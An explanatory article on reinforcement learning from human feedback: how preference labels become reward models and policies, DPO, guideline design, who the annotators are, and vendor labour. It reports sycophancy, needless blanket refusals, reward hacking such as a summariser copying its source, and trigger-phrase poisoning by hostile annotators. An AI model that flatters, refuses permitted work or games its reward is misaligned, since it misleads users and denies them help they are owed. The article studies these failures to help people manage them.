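# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a source of risk in generative AI

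## How human judgements train a generative model, and where risk enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that score well on a measure learned from human judgements. People compare or rate a sample of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict those judgements. Developers then train the first model to score well on these predictions, using far more answers than any group of people could read. They use RLHF to turn a system that only continues text into a chatbot that follows instructions and declines some requests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within "post-training", which is all the training that follows a language model's first long run on web text.

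Developers train models on human judgements because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, yet most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Relying on these judgements is also a risk. If the people judge hastily, share a prejudice or mean harm, the model learns from their errors, and training can turn a slight bias in the judgements into a fixed bias in the model's answers.

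### From web text to preference labels

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next. The result is a foundation model, which is broadly trained and adaptable to many uses. It reproduces the falsehoods and abuse in its training text as readily as anything else there. Suppose a user types, "My houseplant's leaves are turning yellow, so I should water it more, right?" Instead of answering, a pretrained model may well continue with another forum post about an ailing plant, because such a post is likely to come next.

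Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Annotators, the people who write, compare or rate answers for training, compose good replies to a set of prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. It now replies to the question about the plant, though not always well. Sampled twice, it might produce these two answers:

- Answer A explains that overwatering also turns leaves yellow and suggests feeling the soil first.
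- Answer B congratulates the user on spotting the problem and recommends watering every day.

An annotator reads both answers, A and B, consults the annotation guidelines (the written instructions on what counts as a better answer) and marks A as the winner. This recorded choice is called a preference label.

Humans may do only a small share of the work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts and the comparison stage 33,000. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000, with no human labels. To save reading time, the annotators ranked four to nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

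### From labels to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. To fit that number to the labels, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of zero means annotators are equally likely to prefer either answer. If they prefer A in 75% of comparisons, the gap must be ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10; a 90% preference implies about 2.20. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by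 minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

In practice few annotators, perhaps only one, will label the pair of plant answers, so the 75% comes from pooling many comparisons. Across thousands of them, some annotators pick the answer that corrects the user and others pick the one that agrees, and training adjusts the scores until the predicted rates fit the recorded ones. The score of answer A therefore rests partly on labels for answers about tax returns and dog training. Pooling lets a modest set of labels cover questions that no annotator saw, but it also spreads mistakes in those labels to the same questions.

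The formula has its own limits. Adding the same constant to every answer's score for a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 2.3 does not by itself show that an answer is good. The formula treats disagreement as noise around one true ranking, so it cannot distinguish a 75–25 split between careful and careless annotators from one between people with opposed values. It also implies that the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap between two answers' scores grows, but tired people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random, however obvious the comparison.

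A comparison also doesn't record how much better the winner was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example. An annotator always values one kind of answer at 1. The same annotator values another kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but at 0 in the other 60% because they miss its merit. The first kind wins most comparisons, although the second has an average value of 4.

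### From the score to behaviour

The generative model under training is called the policy, meaning a distribution over answers to each prompt. In reinforcement learning the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective, which in terms of optimisation pressure, β, reads:

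maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π₀ the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the answers that the policy produces. It is zero while the policy has not moved and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. A large β makes the penalty cheap. (Rafailov and colleagues, like much of the literature, attach the letter β to the penalty, so their β is one divided by this one, and a high value in their notation means gentle training.)

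The penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves some variety. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues removed it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), their model produced meaningless strings of repeated words that scored well. This is an extreme case of over-optimisation, in which the learned score rises while real quality falls.

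The objective has an exact ideal solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The trained policy is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score, then rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one.

In the plant example, if the starting model gives B twice as often as A and the reward model has learned the gap of 1.10 in A's favour, training with β = 1 triples the odds of A against B, from 1:2 to 3:2. Counting only these two answers, A then appears 60% of the time. With β = 5, the odds grow by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, and A appears more than 99% of the time, although only three in four annotators preferred it.

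Strong optimisation turns a slight majority preference into near-uniform behaviour, which is welcome only when the majority is right. If 55% of annotators prefer B, the bad advice, because it is friendlier, the score gap is only 0.20, which someone inspecting the labels could easily mistake for noise. At β = 10, that gap multiplies B's odds by about 7.4, and the policy gives the bad advice 94% of the time. Real training stops short of this but still shifts the policy in the same direction. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal solution for one of their tasks and found their policy well below it after two million sampled texts, though longer training closed most of the gap.

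The multiplication starts from π₀, so the trained model also keeps tendencies of the starting model. An answer that the starting model almost never gives needs a very high score to become common, and a bias that the labels do not address remains unchanged.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It runs the ideal solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the policy:

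r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + (1/β) × log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and too expensive to compute. But it is the same for A and B, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = σ( (1/β) × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))] )

Everything on the right side of the formula is a probability that a language model can compute, so the developer adjusts the policy directly until the formula fits the labels. For the plant question with β = 1, a 75% preference requires the policy to triple A's odds against B, as before.

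Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation on models of up to six billion parameters. It matched or beat the usual reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the method's appeal to simpler implementation and more stable training.

Direct preference optimisation does little to limit risk, because it learns from the same human labels. Its training rule gives most weight to pairs of responses that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. This speeds up learning from good labels, but a false label that contradicts many sound ones also produces such a pair, and so gets heavy weight too. The developer also no longer has a standalone scorer to test before training begins. An auditor with access to both the starting model and the trained one can compute an implicit score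 from the ratio of the probabilities they assign to a response, but only once training is under way.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

The modern form of the method comes from Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, who worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better clip in each pair, typically within three to five seconds. About an hour of such comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement nobody had a ready formula for.

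Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language two years later, using OpenAI's GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons they could steer the style of a story. Summaries went less well. After 60,000 labels the model had become what they call a "smart copier". On one of two datasets, 98% of the sentences in its summaries were copied whole from the source article. Annotators nevertheless preferred its summaries to ones written by people, 84% of the time on that dataset and 96% on the other. The researchers had not wanted this result, but nobody had made an obvious mistake. The guidelines had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and an annotator can check for copying very quickly.

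A simpler failure in the same project came from a code change that flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Training then pushed the model toward the lowest ratings while keeping its English fluent. Because the guidelines told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt, while the researchers slept. They describe the result as "maximally bad output" and suggest that any annotator should be able to halt a training run, as a worker can stop the line in a Toyota factory.

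Ouyang and colleagues showed in 2022, with InstructGPT, that the method worked on ordinary customer requests. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The training reflected what Ouyang and colleagues called "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

### Human labels in 2025 and 2026

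Human labels are now one of several training signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three kinds of reward in current use: human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Rubrics are lists of written criteria that a language model applies to each answer before a program combines the marks into a single score. Rubric scoring is a form of AI feedback, meaning labels or scores from a model instead of a person. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models trained on preferences apply almost anywhere but need labels and can be opaque, whereas verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check.

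According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates ChatGPT by fine-tuning a pretrained model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then applying reinforcement learning that rewards qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and appeal to users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people. These clicks are also human judgements, but they come from users who have not been screened or given guidelines.

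DeepSeek has gone further in replacing annotators. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company scores easily verified tasks with simple rules and test cases. For other tasks, it uses the policy itself as the judge instead of a conventional reward model, guided by rubrics and trained with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still calls RLHF the dominant method of aligning language models through human preferences.

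The two accounts are compatible if human judgement has partly moved to a different stage of the process. Somebody has to decide what a rubric rewards, and *C2* (2026) finds that most rubric methods take their criteria from human annotators or proprietary models and largely assume that those criteria are correct. When a few annotations guide a judge that scores everything else, each annotation probably has more influence than a single label did in 2022, and an error in one affects more of the scores. Outsiders can hardly measure this effect at any given company. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers published very little about how they trained and evaluated their reward models. OpenAI's frank 2025 post lists the kinds of signal but not their weights.

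### Where risk enters

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. A control, which the paper calls a risk management measure, is designed to lower risk, alone or with other measures. Finding a risk source counts as a control, as does removing one.

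The catalogue is intended for people who write standards and codes of practice, above all under the European Union's AI Act, and it does not rank its entries by importance. Several of its risk sources directly concern human judgement: weak quality control in data collection, people without expertise deciding what the correct label is, and answers too difficult for humans to evaluate, such as a business plan whose quality will show only at the end of the quarter. One of the controls is documenting how a developer collected and annotated its data. Some measures appear as both controls and risk sources. For example, the catalogue lists using one AI model to evaluate another as an experimental control, and the evaluator's errors, such as giving higher marks to longer answers, as a risk source.

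Casper and colleagues sort the problems by whether they arise in human feedback, the reward model or the policy, with a short further group for training the last two together. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They class six of the ten problems with human feedback as tractable, but only one of the five with the reward model. A developer could therefore hire excellent annotators, check every label and still face most of the problems with the reward model. They acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental is not sharp, and the classification reflects their judgement as of 2023. Rubrics have since made some scores easier to inspect, though their results are still reduced to a single number.

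The main points of entry, with their verdicts, are these:

| Step | How risk enters | Verdict of Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Prejudices in web text outlast later training, because the starting model also anchors the penalty | Tractable |
| Choosing and instructing annotators | A small, unrepresentative group sets the standard for all users | Tractable |
| Labelling | Annotators hurry, lack information or pass the work to a chatbot | Tractable |
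| Labelling | A hostile annotator rewards harmful answers whenever a trigger phrase appears | Tractable |
| Labelling difficult answers | Annotators approve errors that they cannot see, and training favours answers that mislead them | Fundamental |
| Form of the label | A comparison leaves out how much better the winner was | Fundamental |
| Reward model | One score stands for people who disagree, and the majority wins | Fundamental |
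| Reward model | Correct labels fit several scoring rules, some of which fail on new prompts | Fundamental |
| Reinforcement learning | The policy moves towards answers that score well and serve people badly | Fundamental |
| Reinforcement learning | The variety of answers shrinks | Tractable |
| Deployment | Users' prompts differ from those in training, and the policy pursues the wrong goal competently | Fundamental |

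Gipiškis and colleagues add two risks, one before the preference stage and one after it. An attacker can poison the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, and because that dataset is small, a few bad examples are enough. After release, a company that adapts the model with its own harmless data can unintentionally weaken the safety training.

Many of these risks start from decisions that nobody outside the developer sees. Coyne lists four: who the annotators are, what instructions they receive, how the developer validates their labels, and how it combines conflicting labels. Technical reports often justify these choices only partly or not at all.

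Errors can also build up across rounds, since developers usually repeat the cycle and collect fresh labels on the newest policy's answers. Casper and colleagues warn that features the reward model overrates then become more common in each new batch, while those it underrates disappear. Once nearly every sampled reply to the plant question agrees with the user, an annotator comparing two of them can only pick the better-worded agreement.

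## Writing the instructions and choosing the annotators

Before annotators compare any answers, the developer has to tell them what makes one answer better than another. No guidelines cover every case, so annotators use their own judgement for the rest. The developer therefore also has to think about whom it hires.

Guidelines affect the finished model only through the annotators' choices, so a sensible instruction can produce a crude habit. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honest admission of uncertainty. The finished model sometimes told users that a simple question had no single answer and listed several, even though the context made one fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that annotators favoured answers that hedged and that the reward model learned to score hedging highly. They say that how different instructions affect a model needs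 more study.

Annotators may also ignore an instruction that takes effort to follow. In 2022, Anthropic, another AI developer, told its annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them that the model often invented web links. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the annotators still often preferred answers with links that led nowhere, though they could have checked the links by clicking on them.

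### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

If a user asks how to shoplift without getting caught, the most helpful answer is also the most harmful. Developers have given annotators quite different instructions about such requests.

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. For the final tests it asked for the reverse, because truthfulness and harmlessness were, in the words of Ouyang and colleagues, "what we really care about". Teaching the model to refuse would have raised design questions that the researchers left for later, including how to keep it from refusing innocent requests. The resulting model usually did as the user asked, even where this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

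The instructions for those final tests show how much detail a workable rule needs. Truthfulness and harmlessness normally came before helpfulness. An annotator could still prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or lending. Annotators still had to judge what counted as "much" and "slightly", and in borderline cases they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

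Anthropic defined helpfulness and harmlessness in far less detail. Bai and colleagues "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. They also collected data for the two goals separately. In one task, annotators asked the model for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which training then treated as the worse one. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

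Reward models trained on only one of these sets did much worse than chance at predicting the other, so the two standards often conflicted. A reward model trained on both could learn when each standard applied, and larger models did this better.

OpenAI now publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". An earlier company post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, put the text in the public domain for other developers to adapt. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, describes the core of the document as a five-level chain of command with specific rules for safety and performance. OpenAI's own rules outrank the instructions of a business that builds on the model, and those outrank the user's. Rank therefore settles conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, and a top-level prohibition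 applies however useful the forbidden answer would be.

Ranking the rules does not settle what each one covers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the example of a rule that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Two careful readers could interpret this rule differently and therefore rank the same answers differently.

### How guidelines produce needless refusals

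Early in Anthropic's project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Later versions still showed traces of this behavior. When one was asked "Why are liberals so stupid?", it replied that it did not understand the question.

Bai and colleagues blame the model's evasive answers on the way they collected the harmlessness data. "I can't answer that" is close to the least harmful reply to a hostile prompt, so it scores very well, and a model can learn it far more easily than it can learn to be useful. Because annotators always picked the more harmful answer, each conversation also grew more harmful as it went on. The data therefore held few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request, and the model learned mainly what to avoid. The researchers had wanted something like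 a "hostage negotiator", who explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have annotators pick the best answer instead of the worst. In early trials of that instruction, however, annotators found it confusing to provoke harm and reward harmlessness at the same time, and made mistakes.

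OpenAI had a more extreme failure, even though its guidelines were much more detailed. For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) hired annotators who had spent months labelling similar material. For each prompt, the annotators collected four answers and scored them from 1 to 7. When the model should refuse a request, a brief and polite refusal earned a 7, a long-winded refusal scored lower, and an answer with forbidden content earned a 1. The first model trained on these labels never gave a harmful answer in testing, but it also refused every safe prompt in the test set.

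The guidelines asked for varied answers but didn't say that the answers to safe prompts should include some bad refusals, and only a third of the safe prompts had one. Across the data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful reply. Safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to spoil the model. The team repaired the data by adding a refusal, drawn from a list of about 50, as a losing answer for every safe prompt.

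The problem with that dataset was that annotators never made certain comparisons. Every label in it could have been correct, so a check of individual labels could easily have missed the problem. The team discovered it only after reinforcement learning had finished.

### Splitting a judgement into narrow rules

In another of OpenAI's experiments, annotators ranked replies to users who had written about self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped a user in another country. Mu and colleagues use the case to show that annotators fill gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions, and that the developer has to pay for new labels to remove those assumptions.

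Their remedy is to replace one broad judgement with many narrow ones. They write true-or-false propositions about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request", and a language model estimates the probability that each is true. Written rules then set out which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. The ideal reply to a request for malware, for instance, apologises briefly and declines without lecturing. If someone expresses a wish to self-harm, the ideal reply acknowledges their emotional state but declines to give methods.

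The resulting score supplements the ordinary reward model, which in this case had learned from labels for helpfulness alone:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wₙφₙ(x, y)

Each φ is a number derived from the grader's estimates, and each w is a weight, with about 20 weights for each type of response. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each prompt, then adjusted the weights so that a better answer's total exceeded a worse one's by at least a point. Adjusting the weights takes minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

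A developer could add a proposition such as "gives a phone number without knowing the user's country" and refit the weights the same afternoon, but only after noticing the hotline problem.

For the main comparison, members of the research team judged answers without knowing which model had written them. They classed 283 of the prompts as ones a model should answer and 70 as ones it should refuse. This test used the repaired human safety labels.

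| Training signal | Answers free of forbidden content | Safe prompts not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Moving from human labels to rules cut needless refusals from about 15% to 3%, but raised the share of answers with forbidden content from zero to 2.7%. The rules get the better combined score, but that score gives a percentage point of forbidden content no more weight than a percentage point of needless refusals. The change is an obvious improvement for homework help, but many people would keep the more cautious model, trained on human labels, for requests about making weapons.

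The method also depends on a capable grader. The largest grader judged 94% of propositions correctly and the smallest 44%, which is worse than chance. Mu and colleagues warn that a grader can magnify its own biases, and that tasks such as judging a good essay are hard to break into yes-or-no questions. They also assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond.

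### Who the annotators were

OpenAI found InstructGPT's annotators through Upwork and Scale AI and selected them with a four-part screening test. The first two parts measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers. In the third, the researchers graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts out of 7. The approximate pass marks were 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the replies. The fourth part asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech. OpenAI included this question because it could not legally hire people by demographic group.

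Such a test keeps out careless people, but it also favours candidates who already judge as the researchers do. The researchers then wrote the guidelines and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this influence. They add that the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts.

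Anthropic chose its main annotators differently, by how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were. At one point roughly 20 people were producing about 80% of the data, or some 4% each on average. Both companies ran voluntary or anonymous surveys of their annotators:

| | InstructGPT (19 replies) | Anthropic, main group (28) | Anthropic, wider group (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
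| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 65 or over | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |

The most common nationalities among the InstructGPT annotators who responded to a survey were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Anthropic recruited most of its annotators in the United States. Depending on the company, a chatbot user in 2022 could therefore have received answers shaped by the preferences of young graduates in Manila or of middle-aged Americans, with no way of knowing which.

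OpenAI checked whether its model suited only the people who trained it. A second group of annotators, who had contributed no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. In another test, reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of other annotators with 69.6%. The gap is small, but all the annotators came from the same two suppliers, so the results do not show how well the model would suit people outside that pool. Annotators could also agree in preferring InstructGPT to GPT-3 while disagreeing about abortion or immigration.

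### Whose opinions the models express

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used public opinion polls to build OpinionQA, a test that compares a model's answers to contested questions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The questions cover topics from abortion to automation. Because the polls offer fixed options, the researchers could compare the probability a model gave each option with the share of a group that chose it.

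"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" (Santurkar et al., 2023) found a mismatch between the opinions expressed by language models and those of the US public about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models tuned with human feedback leaned left. The models reflected the opinions of people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly, and prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the gap.

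The survey of InstructGPT's annotators found nobody over 65, and Anthropic's two surveys found two among 143 people. This is consistent with the result but doesn't prove that the annotators caused it. Older people may also have written less of the web text used in pretraining, and a trained model keeps many tendencies of its starting model. To separate the two possible causes, a researcher would have to train the same starting model on labels from different panels of annotators.

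For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States, and recorded 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants discussed values and controversies, where disagreement is most likely. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can compare groups and work out how the scores would change with a different set of people.

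In a 2025 study, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, to rank four possible answers to each of several prompts on subjective matters. The company then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to its Model Spec. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

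The 80% figure measures something narrower than OpinionQA does. OpenAI chose the prompts, and all participants could read English. OpenAI also points out that the model that applied the Spec had been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the written rules. Some groups could also agree far less often than the 80% average.

### What pooled labels hide

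When annotators disagree about values, strong optimisation exaggerates the majority's preference, as it did with the plant answers. Suppose that 60% prefer one answer to a moral question and 40% prefer another, and that the starting model gives both equally often. At β = 5, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the ideal policy gives the majority's answer 88% of the time and the minority's 12%.

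*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to "hidden context", the things that annotators base their choices on but that the reward model never receives as input, such as their values or the country they have in mind. Similarly, a reward model trained on both halves of Anthropic's data receives two answers and the annotator's choice, but not whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harm.

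With hidden context, they prove, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for each rival it beats on each ballot. This can override a majority. Imagine that a parent asks whether a 17-year-old may have wine with dinner, and that the model produces three answers:

- Answer A explains how to allow it sensibly.
- Answer B sets out the reasons for and against.
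- Answer C declines to discuss the subject.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to either alternative, but everyone prefers B to C, which also raises B's score. If annotators make 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 145 times, A 110 times and C 45 times, so B gets the highest score. The fitted formula then predicts that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 45% do. Without C in the comparisons, A would have scored highest.

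B is a reasonable compromise, and many people would be content with it. But nobody at the developer chose this voting rule, and the result depended on whether the model happened to produce an unpopular third answer. The rule also encourages tactical voting, because A would win if its supporters pretended to like B least.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A narrow range suggests that annotators agree, while a wide one suggests that some hidden factor divides them. The developer can then train the policy cautiously, for example on the low end of each range instead of the average. A reply with a US hotline number might score high with some annotators and low with others, and the wide range would flag it. But if every annotator had Americans in mind, the range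 would be narrow and the reply would not be flagged.

Another approach is to fit a separate reward model for each group. Suppose a group making up 60% of the public values an answer at 10, the remaining 40% value it at 0, and both value a compromise at 5. Training on the average score favours the first answer, by 6 to 5. Training on the score of the least satisfied group favours the compromise, by 5 to 0. However, comparisons reveal only the gaps between answers within a group. The developer can't tell from the labels whether one group's 10 means as much as another's, and so has to assume a common scale. Protecting the least satisfied group also gives every group something like a veto, even a group whose members enjoy cruelty.

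Ouyang and colleagues suggest building models that different groups can adjust to their own values. This would reduce the need for a single compromise. But someone would have to decide which groups get a version, and one group's model can still affect everyone else.

### Testing the guidelines and the panel

The cheapest control is a pilot round, in which a few annotators apply draft guidelines to the same answers and explain their choices. It can reveal ambiguous wording before the developer pays for thousands of labels. Mu and colleagues reviewed samples of labels every week and still had to clarify several times what they meant by "diverse" answers. Their refusal problem nevertheless lasted until the end of training. A pilot should therefore include a small reward model, which the developer can test on pairs of answers chosen to expose faults, such as a needless refusal and a useful answer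 to the same safe question. This test would have caught the fault, because the team's plot of scores on safe prompts shows that the first reward model hardly distinguished refusals from useful answers.

Screening tests work best for skills with an agreed standard, such as spotting a factual error or following a written rule. On contested questions, requiring high agreement with researchers removes people who disagree with them. A developer could screen annotators for the agreed skills and choose the panel separately.

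Stratified panels, which set a quota for each group, address the second. Panel size also matters, because a group that makes up 1% of the public would be missing from about two in three randomly drawn panels of 40 people, whereas a panel of 1,500 would include about 15 of its members. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept their team to 40 full-time annotators so they could discuss difficult cases with them. One compromise is to have a small trained team do most of the labelling and a large panel decide the contested questions.

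These checks are of little use if the developer discards the record of which annotator made each choice. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons got only one label because of cost, so nobody could tell a disagreement over values from one person's mistake. A developer who keeps a pseudonymous identifier with each label and sends some prompts to several people can later measure disagreement and reweight an unbalanced panel. However, this also means storing personal data about annotators, some of it sensitive.

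### Public input and its limits

OpenAI used its 2025 survey to propose changes to the Model Spec. In one version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read participants' explanations and drafted the changes. The automated version can handle far more responses, but the researcher noticed things it missed, including that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

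This gives the public a say in the rules, whereas annotators usually have a say only over individual answers. The public's influence is still limited, because OpenAI did not check with the participants whether the new wording captured what they meant. OpenAI also says that changes are less likely for rules higher in the hierarchy, which makes the most important rules the hardest for the public to change.

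There is a good case for protecting some of them. Survey results don't change facts, such as that overwatering kills a houseplant. On other matters, the people who would be harmed don't take part in the comparison. A participant might like a persuasive political message tailored to one voter, but the danger lies in sending a million such messages. OpenAI's participants judged each prompt on its own, and its reviewers weighed the risk of mass manipulation separately. A majority may also be comfortable with jokes that degrade a minority, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving members of the affected group more weight in such cases.

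The objection is that someone must decide which rules to protect, and at present the company does. OpenAI's own post begins from the principle that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Ouyang and colleagues cite a proposal by the philosopher Iason Gabriel to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. That would require asking people about the principles and the reasons for them, with time to deliberate, but the 2025 survey asked people to rank answers.

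## Collecting labels and checking their quality

Once the guidelines are ready, a developer needs people to apply them thousands of times. Large AI companies usually hire vendors to recruit annotators, assign tasks and set the pace. An annotator may therefore work two or three firms away from the researchers who wrote the guidelines, under a manager who has to deliver quickly and cheaply. Averaging labels can often offset the careless errors this arrangement produces, but not the mistakes it leads many annotators to share.

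### How vendors organise the work

ICCR's *Exploitation of data workers* describes two common arrangements. In one, an outsourcing firm runs an office with ordinary managers. In the other, a crowdwork platform posts small tasks online, lets workers pick them and pays for each completed task, minus a fee. More recent vendors recruit professionals. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which supply AI companies with bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors.

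The journalist Josh Dzieza followed one Mercor recruit, a writer he calls Katya, in a feature for The Verge. According to the Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an AI system interviewed her, and she agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people writing sample questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers called the customer only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Mercor then offered her work rating chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the model followed instructions. The briefing began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed.

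Someone in Katya's position can hardly warn the developer that a rule is ambiguous, because she doesn't know who the developer is.

OpenAI uses similar layers of review. In *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), Cox, a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users, including replies that flatter the user or make the chatbot sound human. Other contractors check the first group's work. According to an internal document that Cox later obtained, some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand people. Having contractors read users' chats raises a separate privacy problem.

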